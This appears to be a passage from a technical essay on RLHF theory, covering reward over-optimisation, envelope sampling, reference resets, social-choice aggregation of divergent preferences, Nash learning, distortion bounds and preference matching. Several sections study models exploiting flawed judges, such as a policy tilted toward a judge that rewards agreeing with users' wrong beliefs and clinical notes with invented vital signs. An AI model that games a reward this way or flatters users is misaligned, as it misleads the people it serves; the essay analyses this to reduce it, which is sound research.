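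where the variance is over the distribution from which the labelled outputs came. The coverage factor is the largest amount by which any policy that training might return could exceed this distribution's probability for an output. Labelling samples from the reference policy makes the factor very large for anything like F.

The envelope distribution minimises the worst case. It takes the highest probability each output could have under the tilt of any plausible reward, then rescales. "Plausible" means within a set distance of the judge, an assumption that developers usually cannot check. In practice, one can sample from the model already optimised against the judge and keep each sample with a probability that is higher for less likely outputs. At β = 0.2, such a model returns F 74% of the time, so a few labels would expose it.

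One test used trivia questions on which the user had stated a wrong belief. The model originally gave the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and tilting the model towards the judge at β = 0.25 raised this error rate to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary samples, but was 2.1% with the same number of labels on envelope samples.

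The second test used clinical notes and a judge that overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers corrected the judge with eight labelled notes, then trained with DPO. Before training, 1.6% of notes had at least three invented vital signs, and quality was 0.651. When the eight labelled notes were ordinary samples, that share rose to 19.8% and quality fell to 0.563. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0% and quality was 0.658. Envelope sampling prevented a loss here but barely improved quality, and the quality scores came from another language model, not from physicians.

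Tempering adds a second dial to the tilt. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino sample in proportion to

π_ref(y)^α × exp(r̂(y)/β)

and use a small set of labelled examples to choose both α and β. A higher α counts against rare responses. In the false-fix example, α = 4 and β = 0.1 give C a probability of 0.969 and F 0.003, for an expected utility of 1.96. No tilt with α = 1 gets above 1.25.

These settings are equivalent to sampling whole responses from the β = 0.4 tilt at temperature 0.25, so they work only because C is already that tilt's most probable response.

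They tested the method on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, where the model scored 63.4% when sampling and 66.1% when always choosing its most probable answer. They paired it with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set, and fitted the two weights on 200 questions. As the reward became less accurate, the combination's accuracy fell towards the model's own instead of continuing to fall with the reward's. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, the fitted weight on it became negative, because its choices then helped identify wrong answers. This is an easy setting, because each question has at most five options and there is no equivalent of a rare response that nobody thought to label.

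A third remedy is to periodically reset the reference policy to the current model. With exact optimisation, this only lowers the effective β, as repeated updates from a moving sampler do, so using a smaller β from the start would have the same effect.

Ackermann and colleagues got a different result when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a separate gold reward model to provide the preferences and the final scores. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets achieved a higher gold reward than any fixed β they tried.

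| Win rate against the dataset's summaries | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Their explanation is that continuing to train after the reward levels off leads to flatter optima, where small changes to the model barely change the fitted reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. Gradient size, sharpness and reward-model error did fall together during each round. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and these assumptions fit text poorly.

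The advantage of resets is not general either. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty by half a point at 0.5B, but trailed it by half a point at 1.5B and by 3.6 points at 3B. Penalising the size of the gradient directly, with no KL term, did best at all three sizes. Resets also take many more gradient steps. The summarisation results still show that the path of training can affect true reward when the theoretical target stays the same, so over-optimisation in a measured policy is not always evidence about the exact tilt.

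### When the tilt can stand in for the true maximiser

The argument that bounded the shortfall also works for an estimate. Let y* be the response with the highest true utility and π̂ the tilt of r̂ = u + e. Since π̂ maximises the penalised fitted reward, it does at least as well by that measure as always answering y*. Rearranging gives

ordinary regret of π̂ ≤ β log(1/π_ref(y*)) + (average of e under π̂) − e(y*).

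The first term is the loss caused by the penalty. Together, the other two measure how much more r̂ overrates the policy's responses than the best response. Reducing β shrinks the first term but can increase the second, as in the false-fix example.

The tilted policy is a good proxy for the maximiser of true utility when the reference policy already produces good responses fairly often and r̂ is accurate on the responses that gain probability. A moderate β is then enough to make good responses likely, and it leaves inaccurately scored ones rare.

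If r̂ is accurate everywhere, the penalty is hardly needed. With an error of at most 0.1 on every response, the response that r̂ ranks first has a true reward within 0.2 of the best, and a smaller β can only tighten the bound. Answers that a program can check come closest to this case.

The reward-tilted policy is a poor proxy when good responses are as rare as overrated ones. If β is small enough for the policy to produce the good responses, it will also produce the overrated ones. A KL penalty separates the two poorly because it depends only on the logarithm of a response's rarity. A χ² penalty or labels on samples from the optimised policy are better suited.

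Errors on common responses have a different effect. The estimated reward (1.9, 1, 2) overrates the checklist but still ranks the working fix first. At β = 1, the tilted policy mostly returns the checklist, because the penalty keeps it on the checklist, the response whose reward is wrong. The maximiser of r̂ is the better choice here because it always returns the fix.

The fitted reward r̂ rises as β falls in all of these cases, so a developer cannot use r̂ alone to tell which one applies. To find the turning point, the developer needs true labels on samples from policies trained at several values of β.

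## What do the two targets become when people disagree?

In the earlier sections, the comparisons reflected a single latent utility, so errors in the fitted reward came from too little data or from a reward class that excluded the true one. When people want different things, there is no single utility to recover, even with unlimited data. The reward-tilted policy is still defined, because training needs only a fitted reward. The utility maximiser needs a new definition, and theorists usually choose the policy with the highest average utility across people.

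### One reward for two groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need it.

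Suppose response A gives advice on application essays and response B explains the grant. Everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with s = 5.

| Group | Share | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chooses A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 60% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 88% |
| Lower income | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 53% |

A wins most comparisons although B has the higher average utility. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons scores A higher by log(0.531/0.469) = 0.125. With s = 5, that difference corresponds to someone who prefers A by 0.025 units of utility. Nobody in the population has this preference, since one group prefers A by 0.4 and the other prefers B by 1. Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user".

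The policy that maximises this reward always returns A, for an average utility of 0.30. If the reference policy returns each response half the time, the reward-tilted policy at β = 1 returns A with probability 0.531 and has an average utility of 0.375. The reference policy's average is 0.38, so training slightly lowers average utility, and a smaller β would lower it further.

The comparisons are misleading because the logistic curve flattens. A gap of 1 is 2.5 times a gap of 0.4, but it raises the chance of choosing the better response only from 88% to 99.3%. If people chose less decisively, their choices would reveal more about how much they care. With the same utilities and s = 1, A would win only 47% of comparisons and the fitted reward would rank B first. The ranking changes at s ≈ 3.8.

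### What a pooled reward ranks by

With more than two responses, the fitted reward follows a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to one drawn at random from the responses that developers chose to compare.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give every response its own score. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to r̂(y) to zero gives

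Borda score of y = average over z of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z)),

where z is the randomly drawn opponent. The right-hand side rises with r̂(y), so a response has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Without a KL limit, maximising the reward therefore returns the Borda winner. At any positive β, the tilt raises responses relative to the reference policy in the same order.

The Borda count gives high scores to responses that do fairly well against most others. Critics object that it favours bland compromises over answers that some people love and others dislike.

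A score of this kind also depends on which other responses are used for comparison. Suppose response C recommends a student loan, worth 0 to the higher-income group and 0.5 to the other. A beats C 58% of the time and B beats C 74% of the time, so B gains more from being compared with C. B overtakes A once C makes up more than about 16% of the responses drawn for comparison, even though no one's preferences have changed.

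Paraphrases can have the same effect. Suppose A and B have three wordings each and developers draw all wordings equally often. A ranks first when the pool contains one wording of C, but B ranks first when it contains two. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. The ranking then depends on how developers measure similarity between texts.

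Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward fitted to pooled comparisons does rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution. The admissions example violates independence, because the students who value A less than average value B more. They also prove that when people always pick the response they prefer, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons.

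People may also gain by answering dishonestly, a known weakness of the Borda count. When choices are noisy, this can happen with only two responses. At s = 1, B ranks first if everyone answers honestly, and the higher-income group chooses A 60% of the time. If that group always chose A, A would win 71% of all comparisons.

Real reward models add another problem because they compute the scores of all responses from the same parameters. If each score could be set independently, a response that everyone prefers to another would get the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can fail when the reward is linear in fixed features. The fitted model may get a unanimous comparison wrong if doing so reduces the loss on other comparisons by a larger amount.

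Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which instruction a rater followed, so the two sets of labels act like labels from two groups of people. Their jailbreak test measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm.

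| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious distributional reward | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses the paper's method, which estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution penalises those that raters disagree about. This ranking is what lowers the jailbreak rate, since ranking by the ordinary score from the same model gave a rate of 32.1%. The test covers only reward models and does not show what a policy trained on them would do.

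### A target that needs no utility

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the reward altogether. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. A policy's win rate against another policy is the average of this probability over the responses that the two produce. The target is the policy whose lowest win rate, over all possible opponents, is as high as possible:

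maximise over π the minimum over π' of P(π preferred to π').

Both players in this game have the same options, so the equilibrium wins at least half the time against every opponent. For preferences without a utility, Wu and colleagues measure regret as the distance from a penalised version of this equilibrium.

If one response beats every other in a majority of comparisons (a Condorcet winner, in voting theory), the solution always returns it. There may be no such response, because a population's preferences can be cyclic even if each person's are consistent. The solution then mixes the responses in the cycle. Halpern and colleagues note that this solution is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Kreweras introduced and Fishburn developed.

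Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of people. Each type is indifferent between most pairs but has one firm preference.

- Type 1 prefers the second response to the first.
- Type 2 prefers the first response to the third.
- Type 3 prefers the third response to the second.

If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, maximising a Bradley–Terry reward always returns the first response, while the Nash policy returns the three responses with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. If the population shifts slightly, to 37%, 32% and 32% (rounded), the reward maximiser always returns the second response instead, but the Nash probabilities change by only a few points.

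They argue that the Nash policy fits the diversity of preferences better. It does in this cycle, but the rule gives minorities no general protection. In the admissions example with only A and B, A is a Condorcet winner with 53% of comparisons, so the Nash policy always returns A and the lower-income students get nothing. (Whether a policy should match the spread of preferences is a question for the next section.)

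A simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two rules can disagree even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. Two-fifths of the simulated people ranked option R first, G second and B last, and three-fifths ranked B first, R second and G last. RLHF gave R a probability close to 1, while a method based on maximal lotteries converged on B, the majority's first choice. Which result is better depends on how strongly people prefer each option, which rankings don't measure. If everyone values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, R averages 0.70 and B averages 0.60. If B's supporters value R at only 0.1, R's average falls to 0.46, below B's.

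Nash learning differs from maximising expected utility even when everyone agrees, because it counts how often a policy wins but not by how much. With s = 1, suppose one policy always returns a response worth 1, while a second returns a response worth 20 10% of the time and a response worth 0 otherwise. The second policy has twice the expected utility but loses 66% of comparisons with the first. Without a KL limit, this difference does not matter for one person under the Bradley–Terry model, since the best single response beats everything else. It can matter when a KL limit rules that response out.

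Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model has a practical advantage over a reward model because, with enough data, its prediction for a pair does not depend on how often other pairs appear. Adding student loans to the comparisons would therefore not change its prediction for A and B. But fully comparing K responses takes about K² evaluations with a preference model and only K with a reward model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a preference model that needs only K evaluations, because it represents each response as a vector and computes preferences from pairs of vectors. On cyclic preferences, this model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry reward did no better than guessing.

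### Distortion as a measure of loss

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility such methods can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best average utility achievable within the KL budget divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over all populations, reference policies and budgets. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility possible within the budget, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

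The benchmark in this ratio is a third target, the reference policy tilted by average utility, with β set so that the policy uses the whole budget. In the admissions example, a budget of 0.193 nats lets a policy move from 50/50 to 80/20. The benchmark uses it to return B 80% of the time, for an average utility of 0.428. RLHF uses it to return A 80% of the time and gets 0.332, so the ratio is 1.29. Once the budget reaches log 2 = 0.693 nats, the benchmark always returns B, RLHF always returns A, and the ratio is 1.53.

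The theory assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same choice sharpness, and that comparisons are unlimited. It treats one prompt at a time, so it does not cover generalising across prompts.

Because distortion is a ratio, it also depends on where the zero point of the utility scale is set. Adding 1 to every utility in the example changes no one's choices but lowers the ratio from 1.53 to 1.12, while the difference in average utility stays at 0.16.

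### Why no method can avoid some loss

Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is inevitable if each person makes only one comparison. In their proof, one valuable response looks the same in the data as many others.

Suppose there are 100 responses and s = 5. A minority of 19.9% values one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special response and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so the special response wins half its comparisons overall. Comparisons between any two of the other responses also split evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.199 and the others 0.080, but it can't be identified from the comparisons. A method that guesses gets 0.081 on average, and the special response's utility is 2.4 times that.

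As the number of responses grows and the majority's small utility shrinks, the ratio approaches

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

which is 2.53 at s = 5 and close to s/2 for larger values. No method can guarantee a lower distortion.

Nash learning achieves this limit exactly, and the proof is short. Let ℓ = (σ(s) − 0.5)/s, which is the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and s. For utilities between 0 and 1, the win rate of y over y' is at most

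0.5 + s × [average utility of y/4 − ℓ × average utility of y'].

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against the best policy within the KL budget. Its average utility divided by 4 must therefore be at least ℓ times the best policy's average utility. This means the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which equals the limit above. The argument works for any KL budget, reference policy and way of sampling pairs.

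Gölz and colleagues suppose that, 1% of the time, people choose the worst possible response over the best. This gives s ≈ 4.6 and a guarantee of 2.34, which they consider reasonable. A policy that meets this guarantee can still lose up to 57% of the attainable average utility.

### How badly RLHF can do

Without a KL limit, RLHF returns the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda winner's worst-case distortion is at least about s when s is large, and at most the square of the Nash limit. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show that when people rank all the responses and every pair counts equally, it is at most twice the Nash limit. At s = 5, this lowers the upper bound from 6.4 to 5.1.

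The same upper bound holds for Copeland's rule, which picks the response that wins the most majority contests. This matters for alignment because, as Halpern and colleagues note, some developers reduce each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward, which makes the ranking follow Copeland's rule. Using only people's top choices is much riskier, because the distortion of picking the most common first choice can grow exponentially with s if there are enough responses.

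A KL budget can make RLHF far worse. A small version of Gölz and colleagues' construction shows how, again with s = 5.

| Response | Utility to 97% of people | Utility to 3% | Average utility | Win rate against N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| M | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| N | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

In a direct comparison, 71% of people would choose L over M. But suppose N makes up 99% of the responses drawn for comparison, and L and M make up half a percent each. Then almost all the data on L and M come from comparisons with N. M does slightly better than L in those comparisons because its few supporters are enthusiastic, so the fitted reward ranks M above L.

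This would be harmless if the policy could return N. But suppose the reference policy splits almost all its probability between L and M, and gives N so little that a policy within the budget of log 2 nats can only rarely return it. RLHF then uses the budget to move probability from L to M and ends with an average utility of about 0.03, when 0.194 was available. The ratio between the two is 6.5, and in the full construction it grows exponentially with s. If developers can choose which pairs to compare instead of drawing the two responses independently, no function of s bounds the distortion.

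Nash learning returns L here, since the policy only has to beat opponents within the budget. Its guarantee assumes that the win rate of L over M is known, but only one pair in 20,000 compares them, so a finite dataset has few or none of the comparisons needed to estimate it.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distribution that supplies the comparisons and the reference policy. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, which cap extreme scores. In what they describe as a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order s × κ, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order s, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

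The example is consistent with this explanation. If developers had drawn their comparisons from the reference policy, nearly all the comparisons would have been between L and M, and RLHF would have returned L.

| Method | Setting | Worst-case distortion | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | One comparison per person, many responses | At least about s/2 | Gölz and colleagues |
| Nash learning | Any budget and sampling of pairs | About s/2 | Gölz and colleagues |
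| RLHF | No KL limit, all pairs count equally | About s | Alipour and Goyal |
| RLHF | KL budget, mismatched comparisons | At least exponential in s | Gölz and colleagues |
| RLHF, clipped rewards | KL penalty, matched comparisons | Of order s | Oko and colleagues |

These results are compatible, and together they support a narrower case against RLHF than the exponential bound suggests. The standard pipeline samples most comparisons from the reference policy, which is close to the matched case. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers are further from that case, but *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. All the bounds describe the least favourable population, so none of them predicts the loss on ordinary prompts.

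### Is average utility the right standard?

Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a varied population. Even this minimum requires comparing one person's utility with another's, and people's choices don't determine how to do that. In the admissions example, suppose the lower-income students value B at 0.5 instead of 1 but choose twice as sharply, with s = 10. They would make exactly the same choices, but B's average utility would fall from 0.46 to 0.26, and A, at 0.30, would become the best response. Assuming the same sharpness for everyone rules this case out, but nothing in the comparisons supports that assumption.

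The average also depends on whom developers count. If only 20% of the students had low incomes, A would average 0.40 and B 0.28 under the original utilities. A company that recruits labelers from a richer population than its users could therefore maximise the labelers' average utility and still choose the response with the lower average utility for its users.

Another objection concerns fairness. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first response. Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is higher for that response. A stricter rule counts only the utility of the worst-off group. (Nash welfare and Nash learning are both named after the mathematician John Nash but are otherwise unrelated.) The table applies these standards to the admissions example,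 using each group's expected utility under the policy.

| Policy | Probability of A | Higher-income group | Lower-income group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Highest fitted reward, or Nash learning | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tilt of the fitted reward, β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.375 |
| Highest Nash welfare | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

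Maximising average utility leaves 60% of the students with a fifth of what they could have had. Defenders of this rule would answer that these students lose 0.4 each so that the others can gain 1, and that information about paying for college matters more than essay advice. That answer is persuasive for grants, but the same rule would favour any minority with extreme enough preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be quite dangerous. The Borda count protects against fanatics by giving extreme preferences less weight, but for the same reason it fails the students who need the grant.

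The two fairness rules return a mixture of A and B, although no one values variety. Average utility, like one person's expected utility, is linear in the policy's probabilities, so maximising it never requires a mixture. A product or minimum of utilities is not linear, and mixing lets each group get something. The reward-tilted policy comes close to the highest Nash welfare here only because the reference policy gave both responses equally often and training barely changed those probabilities.

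Developers who want to use any of these standards need better data than one anonymous comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues explain that such data cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. They cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of types, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel.

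Information about the user could help more than a better rule for combining preferences. A chatbot that knew which students had low incomes, perhaps because it asked, could explain the grant to them and give essay advice to the rest. Average utility would then be 0.70, whereas no policy that treats all the students alike can exceed 0.46.

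## Is there reason to want a distribution rather than the best response?

In the admissions example, a mixture of answers was a compromise between groups with different needs. Some researchers want a distribution even when there is only one user and the reward is correct. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text were the best, we would not want a language model that generates only that text. Maximising expected reward penalises the model for putting any probability on other texts, until it collapses onto the top-scoring ones.

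Their formal argument treats the model as a single distribution over texts, with no prompt. A chatbot that maximises reward still gives different answers to different prompts, so its collapse is less drastic. In a footnote, they accept that there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation and summarisation.

### The tilt as a posterior

Korbak and colleagues propose treating preference training as Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution on evidence. The table shows how the terms of the two correspond in the crash example at β = 1.

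| Bayesian term | In preference training | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | π_ref(y) | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 |
| Likelihood, up to a constant factor | exp(r(y)/β) | 1, 2.72, 7.39 |
| Posterior | π*(y) | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 |

Maximising J is then variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that would take too much computation to calculate exactly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps, and notes that the result was already known in work on control as inference.

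This view usefully separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it. If a chatbot must never swear, for example, the target can be the reference policy with all responses that contain swearing removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. A developer who dislikes the trained model can ask whether the target was wrong or the training fell short of it. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) also classifies alignment methods by their target and how they approximate it.

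Korbak and colleagues also argue from results that training succeeds because of the divergence. They say that reinforcement learning degenerates without a divergence term, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. But unpenalised training does not always degenerate. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with school mathematics, it did better than training with a KL penalty when a program checked the answers. The divergence could also help by protecting against errors in the reward, which would explain much of the same evidence.

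### What would make exp(r/β) a likelihood?

A likelihood is the probability of some observation under each hypothesis, but here nobody has observed anything. Korbak and colleagues describe the evidence as the assumption that the policy is optimal for the reward. They say that exponentiating the reward is the standard choice but not the only one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says that the reward specifies the log-likelihood, and that a stronger penalty gives a more modest update.

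We can easily invent an observation that fits, such as an editor accepting a draft. Suppose the editor accepts each draft with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. At β = 1, the editor accepts 14% of checklists, 37% of answers that name the bug, and every working fix. The accepted drafts follow the tilted policy exactly. But the acceptance probabilities could be computed from any positive function of the reward, so this example doesn't explain why the function should be exponential.

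The Bradley–Terry model gives some reason to use the exponential. Suppose we observe that a person prefers y to some rival response. If the rival is far better than y, the probability of this is almost proportional to exp(su(y)). When s = 1, updating on a win over a rival with a utility of 10 therefore gives almost exactly the tilted policy at β = 1. If the rival is only as good as B, the probabilities are 0.538 for A, 0.357 for B and 0.105 for C. A β of 0.2 corresponds to five independent wins over the far better rival, so choosing β means choosing how much imaginary evidence to update on. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on such settings.

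A posterior is a belief, and a policy that samples from it is only one way to act on that belief. Suppose the tilted probabilities were the chances that each response is the only one that would help the user. Always returning A would then help 40% of the time, and sampling would help 36% of the time. The prior is also odd for this purpose, since 0.70 is how often the model writes a checklist, not the probability that the user needs one. The Bayesian reading supports sampling if the aim is to imitate the range of good texts that the reference would produce, as for a story generator. It gives much less support to sampling an answer to a question about a crash.

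### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, want responses to appear as often as people prefer them. If 51% of labelers prefer one of two responses, the maximiser always returns it, whereas a preference-matching policy returns it 51% of the time. For any number of responses, the policy is

π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y')),

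where the sum runs over all responses. These are Luce's choice probabilities, with the choice sharpness absorbed into the reward.

The tilted policy matches preferences for all rewards only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives every response the same probability. In the crash example, preference matching gives C a probability of 0.665, while the tilt at β = 1 gives it only 0.211, because the reference rarely writes a working fix. A smaller β does not solve the problem. With an even reference policy and β = 0.01, a 51–49 preference becomes 98–2, an effect Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

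To correct this, they look for a function R(π(y)) that, when added to each response's reward, makes the matching policy optimal. At the optimum, the gain from a little more probability must be the same for every response:

r(y) + R(π) + πR'(π) = constant.

Under the matching policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this in gives

(πR(π))' = −log π + constant,

and integrating gives

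R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants C₁ and C₂ don't affect which policy is best, so the problem is to maximise expected reward plus the policy's entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which measures how spread out the policy is. This is the same as maximising J with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

A uniform reference works badly for text because most strings of tokens are gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with one, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. (Lower perplexity usually means more natural text.) They therefore added a large penalty for responses outside a set of meaningful ones. With this version, the divergence from the preference-matching distribution was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 2.23 and 1.16 under standard RLHF. The method is designed to reduce that divergence, so the lower figures show that training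 moved towards its target, but they are little evidence about whether people prefer the resulting responses.

Preference matching also depends on how many ways a response can be worded. If the checklist has eight equally good wordings and the other responses have one each, matching gives the checklist a total probability of 0.44 and the working fix 0.41, even though preferences haven't changed. The ordinary tilt avoids this because the wordings share the checklist's reference probability of 0.70.

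Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90–10 or 20–80. A model that stands in for the customers should reproduce the split, but one that advises the chain can state the percentages in a single response. For recommendations to individual diners, matching the split would please fewer of them than always recommending the more popular dish.

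### Learning a target language model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from a dilemma. As data accumulate, a regulariser should normally fade, but if β goes to zero the trained model becomes deterministic, which the paper considers undesirable in a language model. If β stays fixed, the model can never get far from the reference. The proposed solution is to drop reward maximisation and assume that there is an ideal language model, π_T, whose probabilities people's comparisons reveal:

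P(y preferred to y') = π_T(y)^γ / (π_T(y)^γ + π_T(y')^γ).

Alignment then means estimating π_T, and the paper derives three ways to do it. The simplest fits the policy directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, using the DPO loss without its reference terms and adding a separate KL penalty. The second fits a reward model first, then trains the policy to reproduce the preferences the reward model predicts. The third adds an entropy bonus to J, equal to γ times the policy's entropy. For all three, with the KL penalty set to zero, the divergence of the estimate from π_T falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proofs assume that the class of policies is finite and contains π_T, and that the comparisons cover it well enough.

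The assumption is that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model in which each response's worth is π_T(y)^γ. Then π_T is proportional to exp(r/γ), and γ = 1 gives preference matching. Comparisons determine r but not γ, so they don't determine how varied the ideal model is. In the crash example, with the same comparisons, the ideal model returns C with probability 0.87 if γ = 0.5, 0.67 if γ = 1 and 0.51 if γ = 2. *Beyond RLHF* treats γ as a setting to choose, usually between 0 and 1.

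The paper criticises earlier guarantees as circular because they show only that a method converges to the optimum of its own objective. The criticism is fair, but the new guarantee also depends on its starting assumptions. Someone who thinks the ideal model always gives the working fix would reject the formula before seeing any data.

In the experiments, adding the entropy bonus to ordinary RLHF raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 72.0% to 73.0% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and from 82.0% to 84.0% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with a spread of about one point between seeds. In general chat, the maximum-likelihood method beat DPO by 53.2% to 44.7% on one benchmark and matched it on another. The methods are therefore competitive on these tests, but the tests score individual answers and don't measure whether the model gives each answer the right probability.

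### When variety is worth something

Defenders of utility maximisation can reply to all three proposals that randomising never raises expected utility above that of the best response, because expected utility is an average over responses. An argument for a distribution therefore has to identify something valuable that this average leaves out.

One possible reason to want a distribution is that a user may try several outputs and need only one to work. Suppose a crash has one of two causes, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and each fix works for only one cause. For a user who gets one answer, always giving the fix for the likelier cause is still best, so uncertainty about what the user needs does not by itself favour variety. If the user can draw two answers independently and try both, always giving that fix still works 60% of the time, but a 60–40 mixture of the two fixes works 76% of the time,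 the most any mixture can achieve. For five draws, the best mixture is close to even.

This argument justifies some spread, but not the reward-tilted policy. The best mixture depends on the number of draws and the chance of each cause, not on the reference policy. If the reference gave the first fix 95% of the time, the reward-tilted policy would give it at least that often at any β, and two draws would include the right fix at most 64% of the time. A single response that lists both fixes would do better than any random mixture because it always contains the right one.

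Some goals concern the distribution itself, and *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* points out that no score for a single text can express them. For instance, someone might want half the doctors in a model's stories to be women, although no individual story is wrong. If 20% of the doctors are women under the reference policy, the closest policy in KL divergence that meets the requirement multiplies the odds of a doctor being a woman by four. This is an exponential tilt, but its strength is determined by the desired proportion, without a utility or penalty weight.

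Variety can also help a model learn, because a policy that tries only one kind of solution gets no feedback on the others. The tilt keeps every response within a fixed factor of its reference probability, and Wu and colleagues' guarantee for greedy sampling relies on this property. This matters while developers are collecting feedback, but they could still deploy a policy that returns only the best response.

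Korbak and colleagues add that a full distribution lets developers measure a model's uncertainty, and that they can often find a better answer by sampling several and looking for agreement. These are reasons to keep a distribution inside the system, but the user still receives one answer.

### A guarantee that favours the tilt

Xiao and colleagues show that adding entropy to the reward is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who may alter the rewards within a limit. The same algebra works with a KL penalty. If the fitted reward is r̂ = u + e, where e is the error, then every policy satisfies

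U(π) ≥ J(π) − β log Σ π_ref(y) exp(e(y)/β),

with J computed from r̂. The last term depends on the errors but not on the policy, so the policy with the highest J has the best guarantee. That policy is the tilt of r̂.

In the false-fix example, where the reward model badly overrates one rare response, the error term at β = 1 is 0.05 and the tilted policy is guaranteed an expected utility of at least 0.52. Its actual expected utility is 0.79. At β = 0.2, the error term rises to 2.62, the guarantee falls to −0.94, and the actual expected utility falls to −0.23.

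Unlike the arguments from variety, this argument gives both the reference policy and the exponential a role. But it concerns errors in the reward, and when the mean square of those errors is bounded, the χ² penalty gives a better guarantee.

### Is expected utility the right standard?

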